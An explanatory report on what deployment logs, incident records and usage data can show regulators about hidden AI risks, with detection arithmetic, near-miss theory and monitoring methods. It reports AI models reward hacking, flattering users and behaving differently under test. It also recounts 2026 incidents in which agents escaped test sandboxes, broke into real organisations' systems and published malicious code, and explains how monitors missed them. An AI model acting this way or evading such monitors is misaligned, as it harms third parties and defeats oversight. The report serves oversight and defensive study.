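# What deployment and usage data can show regulators about hidden AI safety risks

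## What deployed AI systems record, and who can see it

Deployment data are the records produced when people use an artificial intelligence (AI) system: logs of what users asked and what the system did, users' ratings and complaints, reports of things that went wrong, and outputs that outsiders can see. Companies keep many of these records for purposes such as billing, repairs and detecting abuse. Public authorities are interested in them because tests before release do not find every danger, and some of the dangers those tests miss may leave traces in ordinary use.

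Several parties handle an AI system, and each sees a different part of what it does. The developer trains the underlying model, a host runs it on its servers, an application provider builds a product around it, and a deployer (such as a bank, hospital or public office) uses that product in its work. One company may fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which is the developer, host and application provider of ChatGPT. By contrast, Mistral's model Mistral Large runs on Microsoft's servers, and the language-teaching company Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4.

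Many systems now carry out tasks as well as converse. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human guidance. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation or agent run. For an agent, it includes actions such as the files it changed, the messages it sent and the servers it contacted.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

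Before a release, developers run evaluations, which are sets of prompts and tasks that test what a model can do and how it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, gives three reasons why the results are a poor guide to how models behave in use. The tests cover too few of the things people will do with the model. Testers often pick prompts because they are likely to provoke a failure, so the failure rate on those prompts differs from the rate in ordinary use. And models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

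The researchers tried to get better forecasts by simulating a release. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model graded the replies, and the researchers used the share of bad ones as the forecast. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts tracked the real rates fairly well (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4 the method predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Calculator hacking is a kind of reward hacking, behaviour that earns a good score in training without being what the developer wanted. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

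Even at a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 prompts, a tester who tried 1,000 prompts sampled at random from real use would have roughly a 70% chance of seeing none. A service that answers a million prompts would produce about 350 cases.

It is hard to rule out that a model can tell when it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations. Developers can look for signs of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam states that it is in a test during safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar, except in an evaluation built on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). This is mild reassurance at best because, as the report acknowledges, a model may be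 aware of a test without saying so.

Conditions also change after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Sometimes the relevant test does not exist. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users to excess, a fault known as sycophancy, and later withdrew the update. The company reported that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users in a trial had seemed to like the model. It had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

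Tests are still necessary. Williams and colleagues themselves regard conventional evaluations as crucial for very rare and severe failures, and it is better to find those failures before they appear in a log.

### Incidents, near misses and signals

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set on it, though each law defines the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses because these events reveal dangerous conditions early. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

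A signal is a pattern in the data that suggests a risk and justifies an investigation, but does not prove the risk. If ten users of one coding agent complain in the same month that it deleted files outside its task, their complaints are a signal. How worrying they are depends largely on exposure, which is the amount of use over which events are counted, measured in conversations, agent hours or, for a car, miles driven. Ten deletions in 10,000 agent runs would be alarming, while ten in 100 million might reflect little more than users' mistakes, though an investigator would still want to read the transcripts.

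### Three layers of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop sort the information that arises after release into three layers, according to what it describes.

Data on model integration and use show which application providers build on a model, and which industries and regions use those applications. One example is the volume of requests to a model, broken down by standard industry code, which hosts usually hold. A government could use this data to find a critical sector that depends heavily on a single model, though companies may object that the figures reveal gaps in the market to their competitors.

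Application use concerns what happens inside a product. The example most relevant to safety is anonymised chat logs from users who have consented to share them. Researchers can study safeguard failures directly in these logs. However, the logs raise privacy concerns, and people who know that others may read their conversations are not a representative sample of all users.

The incidents and impacts layer covers the consequences of a system's use. A government might ask for misuse statistics, such as how many requests a company declined and how many accounts it closed. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report misuse may give them a reason to detect less of it.

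The proposal depends on combining the layers. Usage data might show, for instance, that a handful of systems screen job applications for many employers. A complaint of discrimination against one employer would then be a reason to look at all the other employers using the same system. The narrower task of finding hidden dangers also requires more than one layer, because each provides different information. Request volumes cannot reveal that an agent exceeded its permissions, but they show how much the agent is used. Transcripts can show how the failure happened, and incident records show that it had consequences.

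The proposal was a position paper with a preliminary list of data points, and current practice falls short of it. Ziosi and colleagues describe integration data as limited and often pieced together from surveys and voluntary self-reports, although Anthropic and OpenAI have published some high-level usage statistics. They find that companies collect application data inconsistently, and that the main incident repositories are voluntary and do not interoperate. Models whose weights (numerical parameters) anyone can download and run create a further gap. A cloud company that hosts such a model still holds usage data, but when individuals run it on their own machines, there may be no central log.

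### What each source records and misses

The layers describe kinds of information. In practice a regulator has to go to particular sources, each with its own keeper.

| Source | What it records | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Prompts, replies, and the actions of agents | Developers, hosts, application providers, some deployers | Traffic that the holder excludes or may not read; models on private machines |
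| User feedback | Ratings, complaints, flagged replies | Application providers | Failures that users do not notice, or that please them |
| Abuse-team findings | Declined requests, closed accounts, patterns of misuse | Developers and application providers | Misuse that evades detection; failures with no ill-meaning user behind them |
| Incident reports | What happened, when, with which system, and the harm | The company that files the report and the authority that receives it | Events that nobody recognised or chose to report; often near misses |
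| Public databases | Press stories and submissions from the public | Research groups and international bodies | Events that never became public; exposure |
| Outside observation | Visible outputs, researchers' own tests, traces on other parties' systems | Researchers, journalists, affected people and companies | The prompts and intermediate steps behind an output; most internal use |

Logs are the richest of these sources, but companies' studies of their logs rarely cover all their traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models. Except in one experiment on agents, they left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' traffic, the Enterprise product for businesses, the coding tool Codex, and the API through which other companies build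 on OpenAI's models. They openly list their privacy and engineering reasons for these choices. Much of the work that agents do passes through Codex and the API, so a regulator who received only the resulting rates would still know little about agents.

User feedback can miss sycophancy because users who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Yet OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of the sycophantic GPT-4o, and OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

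People still catch problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. The figure covers incidents in general, so it applies only loosely to dangerous behaviour.

Most of the public databases reflect what the press covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies mostly on news reports. The monitor can bring a known event to a wide audience, but it is unlikely to find a failure that no journalist has heard of.

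### Three meanings of "hidden"

A hidden risk is a dangerous capability or failure that the regulator does not know about, whether or not the developer does. This definition covers three different situations.

A failure may be unknown even to the developer, whose logs could contain evidence of it. Perhaps no one has looked for that evidence, or the failure is too rare or too strange for the existing monitors to catch. The remedy is to search more thoroughly, with better tools for reading transcripts, larger samples, and more outsiders permitted to look.

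A second possibility is that the developer knows about a problem and the regulator does not. Searching for the problem adds nothing, because the developer has already found it. A duty to disclose, protection for employees who come forward, and a power to inspect help more. Existing rules provide these only in part. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and provides no mechanism for independent verification. Periodic filing also has limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that information may be accurate when European authorities receive it and still fail to capture the most consequential effects of agents in use.

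Evidence of a hidden risk may also be scattered across several companies, with no one combining it. If three firms build the same model into their products, each might see two odd transcripts in a year and dismiss them as flukes, while someone with all six might notice that they share a cause. European law disperses records in much this way. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control, and to notify the provider of a serious incident before they notify the authorities. The remedy is to pool the companies' records so that someone can analyse them together, which works only if the companies describe similar events in similar terms.

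A regulator who applies the wrong remedy will gain little. A reporting duty brings in only what companies have noticed, and pooling their reports does not recover what each company left out. Real cases can also fall between the categories. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no measurement to check this against, so neither "nobody knew" nor "OpenAI knew" describes the case well.

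### Deployment inside the developer

For finding hidden risks, deployment needs to include internal use as well as release to customers. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The internal version is often more dangerous, because developers may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a system write code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems.

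Outsiders also see much less of internal use. A public product attracts user reports, press coverage and the attention of researchers and competitors, while Kwon and Casper say internal use generates no such signals. This is true of activity that stays within the developer's own systems, but an agent that reaches another company's servers can leave traces there.

It is unsettled whether the law covers AI systems that are only deployed internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to mean more than public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the EU's law applies to such systems as an open question.

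The definition of deployment should also cover some testing, because an agent in a training run or an evaluation may have a working internet connection, and its actions over that connection can have effects outside the test. Kwon and Casper separate internal deployment from development, where a tool is not yet in operation. That distinction is sensible for many legal purposes, but it is more useful for a regulator to distinguish systems by whether they can affect the world outside the test.

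The control incidents of 2026 support the wider definition. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set, without anyone instructing it to. Many of that year's incidents happened during developers' own internal work or tests on live systems, not during customer use. A search limited to customers' conversations would have missed them, however good its methods.

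## Deciding which risks the data could show

Before asking companies for millions of transcripts, a regulator can estimate whether the risk it is concerned about would appear in them. Some risks would show up at a volume of use that large services reach within a day. Others would not appear in any number of records, so the regulator has to look for them by other means.

### From event to signal

A risk produces a signal only if four things happen. The failure has to occur during the use that the data cover, and some system has to record it. The record has to contain enough detail for a reader, or a program that sorts transcripts, to recognise the failure. The reader or program then has to report it. If one report is enough for a signal, the probability that a single use produces a signal is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

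Suppose that agents delete files outside their task 100 times in a year (all numbers here are invented). Companies keep full records of 60% of runs, their monitors recognise 20% of the recorded cases, and staff report 50% of the recognised cases, so six cases reach the regulator. Perfect reporting would add another six, while monitors that recognised 80% of recorded cases would add 18. Even a crude estimate like this shows which step most deserves effort. It also shows when to stop looking for a risk in the data, because if the rate at any step is zero, no cases will reach the regulator, however many people use the system.

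### How much use it takes

Let p be the probability that one use produces the event, and n the number of uses. The probability that one use does not produce the event is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the probability that none of them produces it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The formula gives about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If ten companies pool a million conversations each, that chance rises to about 63%.

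The ten companies should see one event between them on average, but there is still a good chance that they will see none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million daily queries that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of harm. In a footnote, they approximate the probability of at least one harmful response as n × p, which gives 1, but the true probability is again 63%. The approximation is accurate only when n × p is well below one.

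For a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n ≈ 3/p, which is 30 million conversations in the example. If monitors recognise only one case in five, p/5 replaces p and the requirement rises to 150 million.

By the same formula, if p were above 3/n, there would be a more than 95% chance of at least one event in n uses. So when a search of n uses finds nothing, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p. A company that examines a million conversations and finds no case can exclude, with 95% confidence, rates above three in a million. On a service with a billion conversations a year, there could still be up to 3,000 events a year, or 15,000 if its monitors catch one in five.

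Williams and colleagues found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. They had set in advance the lowest rate they expected to detect, about 0.003%, so their result does not rule out a new misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 33,000 conversations.

The largest services handle enough queries for even rare failures to occur, but examining enough of those queries is difficult. Angell and colleagues estimate that language models receive billions of queries a day, and a one-in-10-million failure would occur about 100 times in one billion queries.

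### Where the arithmetic breaks

The formula assumes that uses are independent and have the same p. Neither assumption is quite true, and the errors can make a search look far more powerful than it is.

Failures may come in bursts, for instance when one operator starts the same faulty agent a hundred times. If failures average one in 10 million conversations but always come in groups of 100, a group occurs only about once in a billion conversations. Thirty million conversations then have about a 3% chance of including any failures, compared with 95% if failures occurred independently.

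A shared p is doubtful because small differences in what people type can greatly change how a model responds. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. The probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 0.19 for one rewording of that question.

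Differences within a company's traffic matter little if the sample represents that traffic fairly, but differences between companies matter more. If only one of the ten companies gives its model the tool that makes a failure possible, the other nine million conversations cannot show that failure, and the chance of seeing it drops from 63% back to 10%. Rates also change over time. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates made during deployment complicate the comparison.

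The recognition step can undermine the calculation more seriously. The figure of 150 million assumes that each case has an independent one-in-five chance of being noticed. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that the monitor cannot detect this kind of failure at all, and a 20% chance that it catches every case. The average is still one in five, but no volume of data can raise the chance of detection above 20%, and finding no cases no longer puts an upper limit on p. This seems more realistic for a failure that nobody anticipated. The same problem arises at the last step if a company has a policy of not reporting some type of event.

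### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The calculation needs a value for p, and a regulator rarely has one for an event it has not yet seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk before the event occurs. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so the method uses each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

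One answer per query reveals little about these probabilities. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, but most did so too rarely for a single try to expose the risk.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from such probabilities as follows:

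1. They draw a test set of queries from the same population as the expected use, and estimate the elicitation probability q of each query.
2. They convert each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which has no upper or lower limit, and keep the ten highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a line at the top end of many distributions.
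4. They extend the line to S = 1/n. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

With 1,000 test queries, researchers can observe the top 1% and the top 0.1%. They then use the line to estimate the top 0.001%, the level that matters when users send 100,000 queries. To find the chance of at least one bad output, they give each query its own probability and compute 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). The queries don't have to share a single probability p, but they must still be independent.

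They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake here, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

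Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of conveying the same instructions. A smaller test used full sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

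The method has limits that matter to a regulator. It assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. The experiments covered only adversaries who do not adapt, and deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets. Because the line is based on ten points, it also depends on which queries happened to be sampled. The method can estimate how often a known failure will occur, but it will not discover unknown ones, because someone has to specify the behaviour before it can be forecast.

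Later work has used a technique called importance sampling to estimate very small probabilities from fewer samples. Researchers alter the model so that the rare output becomes common, sample from the altered version, and weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples this way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for fixed prompts and on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so for a closed model the developer would have to run them or give someone else access.

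### Ranking risks by detectability

The table ranks risks by how likely deployment data are to reveal them, starting with the most likely. The order is a judgement, and a particular case could easily rank higher or lower.

| Risk | Weakest step | Value of more records |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, conspicuous agent actions | Occurrence | High |
| Common, diffuse harms | Recognition | High if joined to data on outcomes |
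| Misuse by careful people | Recognition | Moderate |
| Behaviour that changes under observation | Occurrence and recognition | Uncertain |
| Capabilities nobody has drawn out | Occurrence | None until someone draws them out |
| Catastrophes without milder precursors | Occurrence | The first record comes too late |
| Misuse of open-weight models on private machines | Recording | None |

Agent actions come first because a command that deletes a database or transfers money appears in the transcript as a definite event. Agents also have many chances to fail in each run. Williams and colleagues note that one run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. If each of 200 calls carries a one-in-10-million risk, the run carries a risk of about one in 50,000, and 150,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. This assumes that calls within a run are independent, and it would take more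 runs if failures cluster in the same ones.

Diffuse harms produce many cases. A hiring tool that marks some applicants down slightly because of their names produces thousands of transcripts, each of which may look reasonable. Someone can detect the bias only by comparing groups of applicants, and the log may not contain the information needed to group them.

Careful people can deliberately make their records uninformative by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking requests or spreading it over several services. They also change their methods when a company closes their accounts, so p depends on the search itself. Companies will tend to catch the clumsy cases.

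Deployment data seem much less distorted than test results by models' awareness of being observed. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In evaluations designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the model discussed the oversight process in its written reasoning in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. However, a model could also believe that real traffic is monitored without saying so. The researchers warn that recognising deceptive behaviour often depends on reasoning that openly reveals the model's intent, and that future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

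A billion uses without a dangerous output may show only that nobody asked in the right way. A new tool or a better prompting technique can then suddenly raise p, the probability of such an output, from zero to a substantial level. Testers can deliberately search for such behaviour by optimising prompts or training the model further to elicit it. Jones and colleagues point out that this search can turn up behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behaviour when it explores the wrong kind of input.

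Open-weight models are last because the chain breaks at the second step when people run private copies. Stein and colleagues expect these copies to be scattered among many small hosts. Open-weight models are still among the easiest to study directly. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested with the 313 requests have openly available weights, so a regulator could repeat such experiments without a developer's help.

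### Do near misses foretell disasters?

A regulator needs to find a risk before it causes a catastrophe, so it has to hope that milder events with the same cause happen first. Suppose that 300 near misses occur for every catastrophe. If one in 10 million conversations leads to a catastrophe, about three in 100,000 lead to a near miss. A search of 100,000 conversations then has a 95% chance of finding at least one near miss, while the same chance of finding a catastrophe would require searching 30 million.

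The number 300 comes from Herbert Heinrich, who used insurance data to study industrial accidents in the 1930s. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, a ratio that safety managers usually draw as a triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two claims in this tradition. The first is that more severe events are rarer. The second is that minor and severe events have similar causes. A regulator that wants to prevent disasters by acting on near misses relies mainly on the second claim.

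Heinrich's original data no longer exist, and Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, add that the reporting systems of his time made near misses and minor injuries hard to count. Yorio and Moore therefore tested the idea on newer records, from more than 25,000 American mining establishments between 2000 and 2012. They found that a mine's lesser incidents in one year were associated with a death there in the next. The triangle itself was less robust. It appeared when the researchers graded injuries by days of work lost, but not when they used the mining regulator's categories, according to *The safety triangle*, an ISHN interview about the research. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), again found, with caveats, that lesser incidents can predict deaths in a later year.

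Critics of the safety triangle point out that minor injuries have fallen much faster than deaths. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* gives the American rate of recordable injuries as 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 and 3.0 in 2016. Deaths at work reached an eight-year high of 5,190 in 2016, though that figure is a count, not a rate, so a growing workforce may explain some of the contrast. CSRA's *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, a summary from a research group at the University of Colorado, reports no discernible association between the recordable injury rate and deaths in 17 years of data. A former safety director at General Motors, interviewed in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, recalled that the exposures that killed workers there had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He found this difficult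 to explain to managers because they believed in the triangle.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of incidents at seven multinational companies, offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers judged that 21% of all reported cases had either caused a serious injury or could realistically have done so. In a smaller sample, they traced 42% of the cases with serious potential, and none of the others, to breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes, such as those for work at height. A mine with many incidents may well be dangerous, as Yorio and Moore's results suggest, even though most of its minor injuries have little to do with the causes of deaths.

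This is a reason not to treat the total number of AI incidents as a measure of danger. An agent that bypasses an access control and finds nothing of value deserves more attention than a thousand badly formatted replies, because the same action on another server could have caused serious harm. Companies could lower their totals by reducing trivial failures without reducing that risk.

The workplace evidence is weakest for the largest disasters. The seven-company study deliberately left out explosions and other events that kill many people at once. There is some reason to expect precursors when an agent fails through confusion, since it will usually make the same mistake first where little is at stake. A model that held back from causing harm until it could succeed would produce no near misses, so their absence would not be evidence that it was safe.

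## Searching usage logs for rare events

A regulator that wants 30 million conversations examined cannot rely on human readers. At one minute per conversation, the job would take 500,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 280 people. Language models do most of the reading instead. When a company's staff know which failure they are looking for, they have a model filter the logs for it. Otherwise, they have a model summarise the traffic and look through the summaries for anything unexpected.

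### Filtering for a known failure

A targeted search usually runs in stages. A test that takes little compute, such as a search for certain text patterns, scans every transcript and discards most of them. A capable model reads the rest, and people check whatever the model flags.

Two rates describe how well a stage works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are true cases. It also depends heavily on how common true cases are, so the people reviewing the flags can't work it out from the other two rates alone.

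As an invented example, suppose 100 million transcripts contain 100 true cases. The first filter flags 90% of the true cases and 1% of the other transcripts. A model then checks the flagged transcripts, and it confirms 95% of the true cases among them and 0.1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Transcripts read | True cases flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | 100 million | 90 | about 1 million | 0.009% |
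| Model review | about 1 million | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

Only one in 11,000 of the filter's flags is a true case, even though the filter sounds accurate. After the model's review, people still have to read about 1,090 transcripts, which would take one person roughly a month at ten minutes each. Those readers never see 14 or 15 of the true cases.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the search, the odds that a transcript is a true case are one to a million. Each stage multiplies those odds by its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. This ratio is 90 for the filter and 950 for the model, so the final odds are about 0.086, or one true case for every twelve false ones. For rare events, most of the gain comes from lowering the false-positive rates. A filter with perfect sensitivity would let the search find only nine or ten more true cases, while halving either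 false-positive rate would roughly halve the number of transcripts people have to read.

The 0.1% error rate in the example may be too low. Harmless transcripts that pass the filter look more like real cases than ordinary traffic does, so a model that errs on 0.1% of ordinary transcripts might err on 1% of these. People would then have to review 10,000 false flags, and precision would fall below 1%. A company that quotes an error rate for its reviewing model should therefore measure that rate on transcripts the filter has flagged.

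The search would also produce about 1,000 flags if there were no true cases, so a regulator who receives only the number of flags can't tell whether there were any.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

A search of this kind in 2026 found serious incidents but missed one. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

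The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, a model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case they extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

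The earliest of those runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is likely to miss events this rare. A company that reviews a random 10% of its runs has a one-in-ten chance of finding an incident that occurred in a single run, as two of these three did.

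The July search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a later assessment of all four, Anthropic says it wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and is now investigating the incidents. When they scanned it, they found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had gained administrator-level access and read one person's personal information.

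The January transcript was missing from the 141,006, so no reviewer misjudged it and a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference. Preparing complete records for an outsider exposed the gap.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models train by trial and error), and logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

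The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the large scan as necessary to find the four cases, but Anthropic says its staff knew of all four before the scan started. This matters for judging the method, because the large scan discovered no new serious incidents and only made it less likely that others exist.

How much less likely depends on the scan's sensitivity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a scan that caught only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside company, Irregular, and involved an open internet connection that the first stage was designed to detect. They are therefore a poor test of whether the scan would catch an agent that did damage inside Anthropic's own network. The sources Anthropic names are mainly tests and training, so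 the result provides little evidence about customers' use.

There may also have been milder events, which the wording "similar or worse severity" does not cover. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used various misconfigurations in their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which tests run, without compromising anything outside them. A search that reports only serious incidents would omit these near misses.

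### Transcripts that mislead the reviewer

An agent's transcript usually includes its written reasoning about what it is doing and why. This makes the transcript easier to review, but the agent's explanation can be wrong. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the first three incidents to see which would have caught them, and the results varied widely.

One monitor worked offline, reading transcripts after the fact. It uses a model with written instructions, followed by a second filter, and is meant mainly to catch sabotage. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5, acting as an agent, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. When researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

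Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another of the incidents, an internal research model's reasoning eventually identified its target as real and described the harm. The monitor flagged that passage but not the commands or their results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. Reviewing each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and keeping any that is flagged in either version, would be safer but would roughly double the cost and add false positives.

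A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have stopped 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking cyberattacks by customers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. The company does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because an authorised exercise consists of the same steps as an attack, so nearly every run would raise an alarm.

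Human reviewers at the last stage also make mistakes. Anthropic's monitors also check its training environments for flaws that reward cheating, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company says that by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could fix or filter them. When twelve out of thirteen flags are false, as in the example above, reviewers could easily come to expect false alarms. A regulator could ask a company how often it rechecks dismissed flags.

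### Looking for patterns nobody specified

A filter finds only what someone has thought to look for. In 2024 Anthropic published a tool for the opposite task, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe as a search for "unknown unknowns". It works as follows:

1. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, its language and the number of turns, and leaves out private details.
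2. A second model turns each topic summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then groups those that lie close together.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
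5. The remaining groups go into a hierarchy, which an analyst can browse as a map, coloured for instance by how often Claude refused.

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio identifies broad topics well, but not that it would notice something rare. Processing 100,000 conversations costs only an estimated $48.81, assuming short conversations of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and transcripts of runs that long would cost far more to process.

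Clio's most useful discoveries were patterns across accounts. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that judged them one at a time would have passed them all. Staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. Conversations in another group used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and a third group led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

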